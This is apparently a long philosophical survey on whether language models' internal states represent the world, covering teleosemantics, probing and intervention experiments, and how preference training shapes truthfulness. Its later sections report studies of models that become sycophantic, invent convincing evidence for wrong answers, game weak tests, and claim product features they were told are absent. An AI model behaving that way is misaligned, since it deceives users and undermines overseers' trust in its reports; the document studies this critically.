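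Action makes a clearer difference to function. If a child believes that holly leaves are soft and grabs one, she gets pricked, whatever her parents told her. The results of her actions shape her states directly, so those states have a history of selection that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. In the society that thinks sugar maples are evergreen, a child who climbs one in January could find out that everyone is wrong. A text-only model that learns only from that society's texts and judges has no such opportunity. Robots that learn from whether their actions succeed in the world have part of what the child has.

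A sceptic may also say that a child has needs and desires of her own, while a model has none. She wants syrup, and her beliefs about maples help her get it. This difference would matter on Papineau's theory of belief, which explains what beliefs represent by how they help to satisfy desires. But he doesn't think all content depends on desires. He thinks frogs probably have no states that work like desires, but that their prey-catching system still has a function and its signals represent insects. So a model's lack of needs may show that it has no beliefs, or that nothing matters to it, without showing that its states have no function.

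The sceptic could make a stronger argument from another difference between children and language models, which comes from evolution. Millikan thinks that people inherit mechanisms for learning to recognise certain sorts of things, such as faces or animal species. When such a mechanism produces a new concept, the concept gets its function from the mechanism. If children have such a mechanism for kinds of plant, then a child's concept of maples has the function of picking out a kind of tree from the start, and her parents' approval only helps her find the right kind. The procedure that trains a language model, by contrast, has the function of reducing a loss. Someone who thinks that training can make the model's words refer would have to argue that it builds something like the child's mechanism inside the model.

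These differences matter less for words such as "uranium", which most people learn entirely from others. Only teachers correct a schoolchild's mistakes about uranium. The sceptic can answer that people learn such words with the help of earlier ones, such as "hot", that they learned from direct experience. But then a model's lack of experience with maples is not by itself an objection to its word "maple", and the sceptic has to argue that the model has no direct experience of anything.

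### A target without content

Even if everyone agreed that training had kept a state because it tracked maples, Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin would deny that this gave the state content that could be true or false. They do accept that selection can direct a state at something, which they call its *target*. Mann and Pain illustrate this more modest relation with car headlights that come on automatically. A process inside the car tracks how dark it is and switches on the lights. The process can fail, but one might hesitate to say that it then has a false belief about the light level.

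According to Mann and Pain, Hutto and Myin hold that content must be capable of being true or false and must present its object in a particular way. "Sugar maple" and *Acer saccharum* name the same species, but someone might believe that sugar maples are deciduous and doubt that *Acer saccharum* is. A history of selection involves the same trees under either name, so it seems unable to explain how the two thoughts differ.

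Mann and Pain argue that Millikan's theory meets the first requirement. On her theory, the way a signal's producer and consumer have developed together determines what the signal is *supposed* to correspond to. The signal is true if that state of affairs holds and false if it doesn't, and its truth or falsity explains why the consumer succeeds or fails. A signal can even be true by accident, as when a frog's visual system misfires just as a fly passes. Critics often assume instead that she defines content as a correlation plus a function. But a correlation can't be false. The number of rings in a trunk, for example, simply correlates with the tree's age to some degree.

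They reject the second requirement. Millikan explains how someone can think of the same thing twice without realising it, and her explanation doesn't need two ways of presenting the thing. If a language model had two separate states about the same species, and training had linked only one of them to "deciduous", the model would answer differently depending on which name was used for the species.

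The reply to the first requirement seems sound but limited. Hutto and Myin agree that the frog's state has a function and can fail, and Mann and Pain suspect that without the second requirement the dispute would be only about words. The reply also doesn't help decide between maples and talk of maples, because a state can have text as its target just as easily as trees.

Hutto and Myin think that content in the strict sense depends on social practices of making claims. If they are right, whether the model takes part in such practices matters much more than selection inside the model.

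### Content that matches no human concept

Training may select for tracking something other than maples, talk of maples or human opinion. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's contents may be partly or fully "alien", because its training differs so much from anything in human history. A state might track something that matters for prediction or reward but that people have no word for. For example, it might group sugar maples with other trees that writers associate with autumn colour, but leave out sugar maples in texts about timber. We couldn't translate this state as "maple", and we might wrongly count it as mistaken whenever it departed from our concept of a maple.

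Some philosophers have given mixed answers for the frog too. Nicholas Agar proposed that the frog's state represents small, dark, moving frog food, a description that includes every property that helped the detector survive. Manolo Martínez proposed that it represents the natural kind that explains why these properties occur together. Applied to a language model, his idea favours maples, since the kind of tree explains why texts mention sap, syrup and red leaves together. But people's interests also help explain this, because people write much more about syrup than about roots.

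There may also be no exact answer. Bergman argues that teleosemantics can accept that some representations really do have indeterminate content, which he compares to vagueness. There may be no fact about whether the frog represents a fly or food, just as there may be no precise height at which someone becomes tall. Bergman thinks this indeterminacy needn't spread to human beliefs.

If a model's state is indeterminate between maples and what people believe about maples, then in the society with the false belief there is no fact about whether the model is mistaken. That indeterminacy may be acceptable for a frog, but for a model it leaves the question open in the case where the answer matters.

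Coelho Mollo and Millière think worries about determinacy are misguided once we treat theories of content as scientific explanations. On this approach, we should attribute whatever content best explains what the model does. They say a good theory should also help predict what happens when someone intervenes on a state. If changing a state altered the model's answers about leaf fall, winter shade and when to rake the lawn, but not its habits of phrasing, that would be a reason to say the state is about trees.

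## Whether models trained on text come to track the world internally

Coelho Mollo and Millière propose looking inside a model, changing a state and seeing which answers change with it. Most arguments about selection instead start from the loss formula, the corpus or the judges and conclude what a state must be about. Two theories give internal structure a larger role. In one, the meaning of "maple" consists in how a system's internal states relate to one another. The other develops Shea's idea that states can represent things when relations among the states mirror relations among the things.

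### Meaning as a role among concepts

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, start from phrases that have meaning but no referent. There is no king of San Francisco, yet people can reason about where he would live. "Postage stamp" does have referents, but they don't seem to fix its meaning. We can imagine stamps that are made of clear glass, larger than a house or only online, and they would all be stamps because people pay for them and use them to get letters delivered. Piantadosi and Hill conclude that the term's meaning lies mainly in its *conceptual role*, its relations to concepts such as payment, letter and delivery.

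The role of "maple" includes its links to the claims that maples are trees, that their sap makes syrup and that their leaves turn red and fall. On this theory, a model has part of the word's meaning if its internal states stand in the corresponding relations. So nobody can work out what a model means from its architecture, training data or objective, and the absence of a term for maples in the loss formula doesn't show whether the model means anything by the word. The theory also seems to imply that two models with identical internal numbers mean the same by "maple", whatever their histories, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that only history can give a state its content.

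Piantadosi and Hill treat it as an empirical question whether predicting text produces the right relations, and they expect the answer to be partly yes. People's concepts shaped what they wrote, so a learner may be able to infer the concepts from the writing. They compare this to building a theory of gravity from measurements of the moon's movement, which gravity produced. They also cite AlphaFold, a network that predicts the shapes of proteins. It often arranges a protein correctly around the place where a zinc ion belongs, though it was trained without them. However, AlphaFold learned from the shapes of proteins, not from what people wrote about them.

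Conceptual role doesn't settle reference by itself. People on Earth and Twin Earth could give "water" the same role while referring to different liquids. Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional aspect of a word's role that matters for some concepts but not others.

The theory also has difficulty accounting for error. Suppose a model's state for sugar maples is linked to "evergreen" instead of "deciduous". The model might have a false belief about sugar maples, or it might have a different concept under the same name. The theory can count this as a mistake only if it distinguishes the links that determine what the concept is about from those that only encode a belief about it.

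### Why a match is not enough

A *structural correspondence* pairs internal states with things so that relations among the states match relations among the things. The standard example is the rat hippocampus, where each *place cell* is most active when the rat is in a particular location, and cells for neighbouring locations tend to be active together. The connections between the cells therefore mirror the layout of the rat's surroundings, and according to several models of route-planning, the brain uses these connections to find the shortest way to a goal.

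In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected to relying on structure alone because matching structures are too easy to find. For example, four internal states that form two close pairs can be assigned, one each and in any order, to a maple, a teapot, a Tuesday and the moon. If we call two of these things "akin" exactly when their assigned states are close, the structures match perfectly, whichever of the 24 possible assignments we chose. If matching structure were enough for content, the states would represent any four things.

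Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, answers that one can't choose the relations so freely. The relation inside the model is fixed in advance as the cosine distance between vectors, which is based on the angle between them. The relations outside it must be ones that people can interpret, such as distance in space or being a kind of something, which excludes "akin". This restriction answers Newman. Søgaard adds that models match the world only loosely, so objections to perfect matches don't apply, but this doesn't help because loose matches are easier to find than perfect ones.

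Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that words for similar colours produced similar activations in three language models. The match with how colours look was modest but statistically significant. In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Williams points out that the models may depend only on which words occur near "turquoise" and "navy". If patterns of word use mirror the colours, then a model's internal states that match those patterns will also match the colours as a side effect. Similarly, the states for maples and oaks might be similar because both words occur near "rake" and "acorn-coloured", not because both trees drop their leaves.

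Williams therefore adopts Shea's requirement that the system *exploit* the match. Its processing must be sensitive to the internal relation. Differences in colour between someone's neurons would represent nothing, even if they happened to mirror something outside, because nothing in the brain responds to them. The system's success must also depend on the match. Distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain might happen to mirror distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but this wouldn't explain how the frog catches flies.

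A model whose tasks are all textual could still meet the second requirement by using facts about the world as a step towards predicting the next word, like the person who predicted a forester's diary by working out the season. In Williams's example, a model imitating someone who is bad at geography might start from the real capitals and then depart from them. But it might also go straight from one word to the next, and one has to look inside the model to find out which it does.

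### Reading a state and changing it

Suppose researchers run 1,000 sentences about trees through a model and record the activations at one layer, a vector $x$ of several thousand numbers for each sentence. They label each sentence by whether the tree sheds its leaves, then train a *probe*, a small separate program, to predict the label from $x$. A *linear* probe only multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If it correctly labels 95% of sentences about trees it was not trained on, the activations contain information about leaf fall.

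A complicated probe might learn much of the information from its training labels rather than find it in the model's activations. For example, it could learn which trees are deciduous and need only each tree's name from the activations. Researchers guard against this with simple probes, new test cases and comparisons with untrained networks, but none of these precautions shows that the model uses the information the probe finds.

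An *intervention* can show use. Researchers change the activations while the model is running, for example by adding a vector $v$ that the probe associates with keeping leaves:

$$x' = x + \alpha v$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the size of the change. If the model now answers "evergreen" instead of "deciduous", its later layers use something that the researchers changed. This could be information about leaves or a tendency to write "deciduous" after certain names. Distinguishing between them requires cases in which a tree's leaf type differs from the word that usually follows its name.

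### A board inferred from moves

In the best-known experiment, described in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on records of the board game Othello instead of ordinary text. Two players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The model received only lists of moves, such as "E3", with no description of the rules or the board. Its main training set was 20 million computer-generated games of random legal moves.

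After training, the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. When the researchers removed every game that began with one particular opening, out of four possible, a model trained on the rest still had an error rate of 0.02%, so memorisation alone doesn't explain the low error rate.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to read whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong. A more flexible, nonlinear probe got 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

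To test whether the model used this information, they adjusted its activations until the probe's reading changed for one square, then checked whether the model's predictions were legal on the altered board. Each legal move it missed and each illegal move it included counted as an error. Across 1,000 altered positions that a legal game could reach, the model averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 when its original predictions were scored on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions that no legal game could reach, it averaged 0.06, compared with 2.59. The results on the impossible positions are the strongest evidence, because no training game could have contained those positions.

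The need for a nonlinear probe left some doubt about how much of the result came from the probe rather than the model. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, largely removed this doubt by labelling each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Linear probes reached 99.6% accuracy with these labels, compared with 75% for black and white. The rules are the same for both players, so this coding lets the model use one method on every turn. Adding a single vector at each layer also changed the predicted moves as expected, with 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without the change.

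Nanda and colleagues also found that, from about the middle of the game, the model often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where its internal board state became fully correct. They suggest that simpler methods may work once few squares are empty. But changing that internal state late in a game still changed the model's moves, so it seems to have more than one way of finding them.

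Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They reported up to 99% accuracy in linking the models' internal features to the board without supervision, and found that different models learned similar features. In 2025, however, Keyon Vafa and colleagues found that when they trained Othello models further to reconstruct the board, the models often got discs wrong, but the mistaken board tended to allow the same next moves as the real one. This suggests that the models had kept little information beyond what helped them predict the next move.

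Othello-GPT tracks the position on the board, at least in the respects that affect legal moves, and uses that information. This is strong evidence that next-token prediction can produce more than a list of which words go together, as we would expect from the argument from compression. It is weaker evidence that a model trained on sentences about maples tracks the trees themselves. The moves in a game of Othello completely determine the board position, and Li and colleagues note that it is easy to write a program that computes the position from the moves. The position is therefore also a complicated property of the text. No record in the training set is mistaken about the board, and the random games were never played on a physical one. By contrast, no number of sentences about sugar maples determines whether the trees shed their leaves.

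### Streets and orbits

In 2024, Vafa and another group of colleagues had trained models on text that described movement through a physical place: turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The models nearly always proposed turns that a driver could make, and they did well on existing tests for an internal map. But when the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by the models' routes, it contained many streets that don't exist, including some that would have to pass over other streets. When the researchers forced detours, the models often failed to find a way to the destination.

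The study's central test compares two routes that lead to the same corner and have the same destination. The same continuations are possible from there, so a model that tracked only its location and destination would treat the two routes alike. The taxi models often treated them differently, which suggests that their predictions depended partly on the particular text of the route so far. This supports the view that the models partly tracked streets and partly tracked sequences of directions.

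The 2025 study by Vafa and colleagues also bears on Piantadosi and Hill's comparison with the moon. The researchers trained a model on the simulated paths of planets, and it predicted their future positions well. When the researchers trained it further to predict the force on each planet, its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravity, and the formulas that best summarised them made no physical sense and varied with the sample. A model can therefore predict movements that gravity produces without learning a theory of gravity.

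These failures are evidence against an accurate and unified model of the world, but they do not directly show that the model's internal states represent nothing. A map with invented streets can still represent New York, though badly. A state might also track where a planet is without tracking the force that moves it. The taxi result is a more serious problem for the view that these states represent the world than a few false streets would be, because if no single state guides the model whenever it is at a given corner, it is unclear what would represent that corner.

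### Places and dates

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) examined models trained on ordinary text, mainly the Llama 2 family. They ran the names of nearly 40,000 places through the models and, without training the models further, trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude. For the largest model, the probe accounted for 91% of the variation in the positions of places outside its training data. Probes on the same model accounted for 84% of the variation in when historical figures died, but only 36% of the variation in the positions of places within New York City, many of which are obscure.

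Such a probe might detect only which country a place is in and learn the country's coordinates from its own training data. To check this, Gurnee and Tegmark removed one country at a time from that data. They measured the error for each place as the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own prediction was, so random guessing scores 0.5. For the largest model, the average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164 when the country was missing. The probe tended to put the missing country in roughly the right direction from the others but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model had learned its own geography, in coordinates that the probe had to translate.

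They then tested whether the model uses this information by changing single neurons in the smallest Llama 2 model. When a prompt named a song, film or book and ended "was written in 19", holding one neuron at different values changed the predicted decade. Setting another neuron to zero raised the loss on "Europe" after "Mount Etna, one of the tallest active volcanoes in" by 1.97 nats, which made the word about seven times less probable. This was the largest effect among the contexts they examined for that neuron. Setting a third neuron to zero mainly affected predictions of climate codes and temperatures. The model may have been using a place's location to work out its climate, or the neuron may respond to a standard way of describing tropical weather.

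The experiments support the claim that the models have internal states that match geography and that some of these states affect what the models write. The experiments don't show that the match with places matters more than the match with patterns in text. Earlier researchers had used such patterns, including how often city names occur together, to recover rough positions for a few hundred cities.

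Williams discusses a 2023 study in which Chen and colleagues trained similar probes on two smaller models, then pushed the activations for a city towards or away from the values that fitted its real location. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while pushing them closer helped only slightly. But Williams objects that the models had been trained only to predict text, so their success should be measured by how probable their answers were, not by whether they were true. Chen and colleagues also didn't test whether disturbing a match between the activations and patterns of word use would have a similar effect.

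### Recalling a fact

Experiments on capital cities show more clearly how a model can use a relation between its states. Williams describes work by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who found that a model answered "Warsaw" when asked for Poland's capital by adding a particular vector to its activations in certain layers. When the researchers added this vector while the model was processing "China", it tended to produce "Beijing", and with "Somalia" it produced "Mogadishu". The intervention had no effect in 37% of cases, and in many others it only made the right capital more probable.

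In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic carried out related interventions on a deployed model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answered "Austin". The researchers found that internal features associated with Texas contributed to this answer, although the prompt didn't mention Texas. When they replaced these features with ones associated with California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model seems to have gone from the city to the state and then to its capital, rather than relying only on a direct link between "Dallas" and "Austin".

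Both studies show that models use organised internal relations, not just a separate stored answer for each question. But "California" and "Sacramento" are linked in people's writing as well as in fact, so the results could mean that models track places, words or people's beliefs about places.

To test whether a model's internal states track the facts or the word patterns in text, Williams proposes an experiment that uses mismatches between the two. For example, texts may mention Australia more often with Sydney than with Canberra, its capital. Researchers could adjust the model's internal states to fit either the real capitals or the word patterns more closely, and see which change improves its performance more.

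Researchers could take a model trained on the invented corpus, where 70% of texts call sugar maples evergreen, and move its internal state for sugar maples closer to its state for oaks, which also shed their leaves, or closer to its state for hollies, which are evergreen, as most of the texts say sugar maples are. They would then measure the model's predictions across many kinds of text. Moving the state toward hollies might improve predictions of what follows "Sugar maples are", while moving it toward oaks might improve predictions in passages about raking leaves or light in a winter wood. Improvement would mean a lower loss for a model with only pre-training and more true answers for a model trained to give them.

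### True, likely or widely believed

Some researchers have looked for an internal state that marks any statement as true or false, whatever its subject. Early attempts had trouble with negation. Levinstein and Herrmann showed in 2023 that one set of probes failed on statements containing "not", which suggests that the probes had detected something that only correlated with truth in their training examples.

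Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used simple statements about cities, numbers and the meanings of Spanish words, along with negated versions of some of them. They subtracted a Llama 2 model's average activation over the false statements from its average over the true ones, which gave a direction pointing from falsehood towards truth. In the two larger models, probes trained only on statements about which of two numbers is larger classified statements about the meanings of Spanish words as true or false with more than 95% accuracy.

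Likely sentences are often true, so the direction that separates true statements from false ones might only track how plausible the text is. Marks and Tegmark tested this. After "The city of Paris is not in", the largest model gave "France" a higher probability than any other country, although it makes the sentence false. Across their negated statements about Spanish words, the correlation between truth and probability was −0.89, so a probe for plausibility should fail there. They also trained probes to distinguish likely from unlikely endings in text that made no factual claims. On some sets of statements where probability was a poor guide to truth, those probes did worse than chance at identifying the true ones. The activations therefore contain information about truth beyond the text's probability.

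The intervention experiment is less clear. Marks and Tegmark gave the model a statement followed by "This statement is:" and moved its activations along the truth direction. They scored the effect on a scale from 0, meaning no change, to 1, meaning the model called false statements true as confidently as it did true ones. For example, suppose the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE" averages 0.6 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones. If the intervention raises the average for false statements to 0.42, it closes 1.02 of the 1.2 gap and scores 0.85.

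In the 13-billion-parameter model, the direction from the statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 when used to make false statements seem true and 0.97 when used to make true statements seem false. The direction from merely likely text scored 0.70 and 0.54. The researchers tested both directions on unnegated statements about Spanish words, where truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95, and they suggest that this may explain the scores for the likely-text direction. So the probes separate truth from plausibility better than the interventions do.

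Marks and Tegmark also acknowledge that they can't separate truth from common belief, because they chose uncontroversial statements. Paris is in France, for example, and nearly everyone with an opinion on the matter believes that it is. If nearly everyone thought that sugar maples were evergreen, the same method might find a direction that grouped "Sugar maples are evergreen" with the true statements.

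Common misconceptions provide a better test. In 2023 Kenneth Li, who had led the Othello study, and other colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief. They found directions in a model's activations that separated true answers from false ones, and shifted the activations along those directions as the model wrote. In Alpaca, a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, this raised the share of truthful answers from 32.5% to 65.1%.

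This result counts against the view that models track only popular belief, since the model had information that helped it reject popular errors. However, the researchers found the directions using labelled answers to questions of the same kind, and experts have usually written corrections of popular errors. The directions might therefore mark what experts say, or even the cautious style in which people correct misconceptions, rather than what is true.

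### What internal structure adds to history

Søgaard uses such results to compare five positions on whether language models have semantics. He distinguishes links between expressions, such as the inference from "maple" to "tree", from reference to things. He then asks whether reference comes from structure inside the model or from outside causes, and whether it requires human feedback.

| What language models have | Who holds the position, according to Søgaard |
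|---|---|
| Syntax but no meaning | Bender and Koller |
| Links between expressions but no reference | Piantadosi and Hill; Baggio and Murphy |
| Reference through internal structure | Søgaard, in earlier work |
| Reference through chains of communication | Mandelkern and Linzen; Koch; Lederman and Mahowald |
| Reference only in chatbots that learned from feedback | Butlin; Coelho Mollo and Millière |
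| Reference through both internal structure and outside causes | Søgaard, in his 2025 paper |

The fifth row doesn't quite fit Coelho Mollo and Millière, who also argue that pre-training alone can give some states content in limited domains.

Søgaard supports reference through structure by pointing out that researchers can match the word vectors of two languages closely enough to extract a bilingual dictionary, without knowing in advance which words correspond. They can also match vectors from language models with those from image models. He says this supports a *weak* referential semantics, so called because it links words to another representation of the world and not to the world itself. The match with images is better evidence that words are linked to things like maples, since the match between languages might show only that English and German speakers write about similar things.

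However, it is the researchers who find and use these matches. Søgaard argues that the models use them too, since they draw inferences from distances and directions between vectors, and since models with closer matches tend to perform better. But better training might produce both the closer match and the better performance, without one explaining the other. Williams's proposed intervention would test this directly.

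Søgaard also argues that a word's history can't be all that matters. Suppose two models learn from the sentence "Benny slams the door", and both later complete "Benny slams the" with "door". The first relies on the link between "slams" and "door", and the second on a link between "Benny" and "door". The first seems to understand the sentence better, even though both learned from the same text. Someone who thinks that models inherit reference can accept this and still say that "door" refers to doors in both cases, because using a word that refers is different from understanding it.

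In his view, different words can refer in different ways. An account based on internal structure fits colour words, because colours are largely identified by their relations to each other, while one based on a chain of speakers fits personal names. "Sugar maple" could refer either through the people who passed the term on or through internal states that group sugar maples with other trees that lose their leaves.

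## Whether human approval follows truth in practice

Experiments on a model's internal states can show what it tracks, but not why training kept those states. The argument from post-training can explain this only if the judges' choices depend on the facts, so it matters what judges reward in practice.

### What people choose between two answers

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong. They took 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for helpfulness, using data Anthropic had collected. GPT-4 labelled each pair for 23 features, including which answer was more truthful and which matched the user's beliefs. The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature affects people's choices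 when the other features stay the same. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices it had not been fitted to.

Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the features that most increased the probability that people would prefer an answer, but truthfulness increased it too. No single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points. The evidence about truthfulness is indirect, because the labels are GPT-4's opinions of the answers, not the results of fact-checking.

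Sharma and colleagues tested human judges more directly, using 266 common misconceptions. For each one, crowd-workers without internet access compared a correction that included an explanation with a persuasive answer that agreed with the misconception. To make the persuasive answer as convincing as possible, the researchers generated 4,096 candidates and used the one a reward model scored highest. The crowd-workers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for misconceptions that the model Claude 2 was more inclined to accept.

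The reward model used to train Claude 2 preferred a sycophantic answer that agreed with the user's misconception to a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation to the sycophantic answer, though for the hardest misconceptions it chose the sycophantic answer 45% of the time. Both corrections were equally true, so the explanation must have made the difference.

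The researchers also told a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 of its answers to each misconception and kept the one that scored best. When the Claude 2 reward model, which stands in for human approval, scored the answers, about 75% of those kept for the hardest misconceptions were sycophantic. With an idealised judge that always preferred the truth, the figure was about 25%. Averaged over all the misconceptions, selection by the reward model made the answers more truthful, but much less so than selection by the idealised judge.

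The assistants of 2023 behaved as one would expect after such training. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. When a user hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, the accuracy of one Llama 2 model fell by up to 27%. However, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* that research on sycophancy does not measure how people perceive the answers. Some answers that researchers count as flattery may therefore not please anyone.

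### Deference before and after post-training

Developers stopped using those assistants long ago, and their behaviour doesn't show which stage of training produced it. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 versions of openly released models, from base models through fine-tuning and preference training to the final releases. Each version answered multiple-choice questions with and without a suggestion such as "I think the answer is B".

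Most earlier studies counted how often a model changed its answer. Yao and colleagues argue that this count mixes a suggestion's influence on the model with the model's initial confidence in its answer. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, "deciduous", a probability of 0.9 and "evergreen" 0.1. "Deciduous" then leads by $\ln 9$, about 2.20, in log-odds. If a user's suggestion reduces this lead by 1.5, the model still prefers "deciduous". The same suggestion would reverse an answer held at 0.6 to 0.4, where the lead is only 0.41. A model that rarely changes its answers may be influenced just as much as one that often does.

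Separating influence from firmness showed that deferring to claims and abandoning answers have different origins. Every base model already deferred to claims in the prompt, and deferred more to a professor than to someone described as unreliable. But base models mostly kept their answers when the user merely objected. Every version with later training abandoned its answers more often than its base model, at every level of firmness. When the objection named an alternative, most of these versions gave up firmly held answers nearly as often as loosely held ones.

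A model that defers to a professor may still be tracking the facts, since a professor of botany is more likely than a stranger to be right about maples. Abandoning a firm answer after a bare objection is harder to defend, because "Are you sure?" contains no information about trees. Preference judgements can't be the only cause, though, since versions fine-tuned only on example answers also abandoned their answers. All the models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and the largest deployed models may behave differently.

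### Wrong answers that became more convincing

Judges may approve of a false answer because it flatters them, or because they can't tell it is false. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, studied the second problem with two tasks. In one, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. Its reward came from a reward model trained on people's judgements. In the other, the model wrote a program and received a reward if the program passed the problem's two simplest tests. The researchers chose this reward because people in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

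People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which were which. They had 3 minutes for each answer and 10 minutes for each program:

| Task and reward | Rise in approval, in percentage points | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model made for this task | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
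| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely increased how often the outputs were correct. On the story questions, the model learned to invent more convincing evidence and to argue for wrong answers more consistently. When Wen and colleagues instead rewarded only correct answers, or programs that passed every test, the outputs became more accurate. Training then had much less effect on how often judges approved of wrong outputs.

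*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, seriously qualifies these results. They examined the code and found that the reward models were never given the story, so these models could assess how an argument sounded but could not check it against the text. The model in training received only the opening of each story, and by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of these shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer. Wen and colleagues replied that limited information was part of the design, because real judges often lack information too.

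Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with the general reward model, but gave both models the whole story, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they kept the newer model and the reasoning but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or the other two set-ups, so their result doesn't show how often people would have approved of wrong answers.

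The two papers' results agree with the argument from post-training on its most important point. Training improved accuracy when the source of the reward could check the story, and otherwise improved something else. But the facts in question were about what a story contained, and neither paper tested whether judges can reward truth about anything outside a text.

### Claims that part from the model's own information

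A model that has the relevant information may still say something else if that pleases people more. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested this in a simulated shop, where a shopper asks an assistant for a product with a certain feature. The researchers told the assistant that the cheapest product had the feature, that it lacked it, or nothing about it either way. They compared small Llama models before and after training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction. For Llama-3-8b, the assistant claimed that the product had the feature this often:

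| What the assistant had been told | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Nothing about the feature | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Before training, the assistant was 76 percentage points more likely to claim the product had the feature when it did than when it didn't. After training, the difference was 30 points, so its claims still depended on the facts, but much less.

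Liang and colleagues also estimated what the model "believed" by asking it a multiple-choice question about the feature and recording the probability of its answer. They define a *Bullshit Index* as 1 minus the absolute correlation between these probabilities and the model's claims. It is 0 if the claims follow the beliefs perfectly and 1 if the two are unrelated. The index measures indifference to the truth, so a model that always claimed the opposite of what it believed would also score 0. Training raised the index by about 0.29. The model's beliefs seemed no less accurate after training, so it still had the information but had become less likely to report it.

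"ChatGPT is bullshit" (2024) treats indifference to truth as a consequence of what such systems are designed to do. In this experiment, that indifference varied in degree, and training on satisfaction increased it. The result gives reason to consider the content of a model's states separately from the content of its sentences. The state that registered the missing feature may have kept its content, while something other than that state increasingly produced the sentence "It has the feature."

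In this experiment, the assistant was rewarded before the shopper could find out whether its claim was true. If shoppers had rated the assistant after the product arrived, false claims would have lowered their approval.

### Why a preference for truth may not be enough

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive a formula for how preference training changes any feature of a model's answers. They apply it to sycophancy, but it works equally well for truth. Let $g$ be 1 for a true answer and 0 for a false one, so that its average is the share of true answers. In the notation of the earlier formulas,

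$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g] \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z}$$

The left side is the change in the share of true answers, and $Z$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the earlier model's answers. The covariance on the right is positive if the earlier model's true answers tend to have larger values of $e^{r/\beta}$ than its false ones. The formula follows from the exact solution for $\pi^*$.

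For the judges in the maple example who went by familiarity, the covariance is about −0.52 and $Z$ is about 2.72, so the share of true answers falls from 0.30 to 0.11, as before.

Because the formula puts the reward in an exponent, a few false answers with very high scores can outweigh many true answers with good ones. Suppose half of a model's answers are true, and each true answer scores 1. Of the false answers, 90% score 0, and the other 10% are so persuasive that they score 3. The false answers average only 0.3, so the judges prefer true answers on average. Gentle training ($\beta = 10$) raises the share of true answers slightly, to 52%, but strong training ($\beta = 0.5$) lowers it to 15%.

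So besides asking whether judges prefer true answers on average, we need to know what share of the very highest-scoring answers are true and how strongly developers train towards the reward. Shapira and colleagues report that in their computational experiments, rewards that favoured agreement over correction were common and changed models' behaviour in every configuration they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop sycophancy from increasing.

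The problem has also appeared outside experiments. Shapira and colleagues cite a 2025 account in which OpenAI said a model's behaviour got worse after an update, and linked this to training that gave too much weight to short-term preference signals. Chandna and colleagues accept that production systems have learned to mislead people, but say this happened when developers trained on users' own feedback, which differs from paid annotators' judgments.

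### False sentences without flattery

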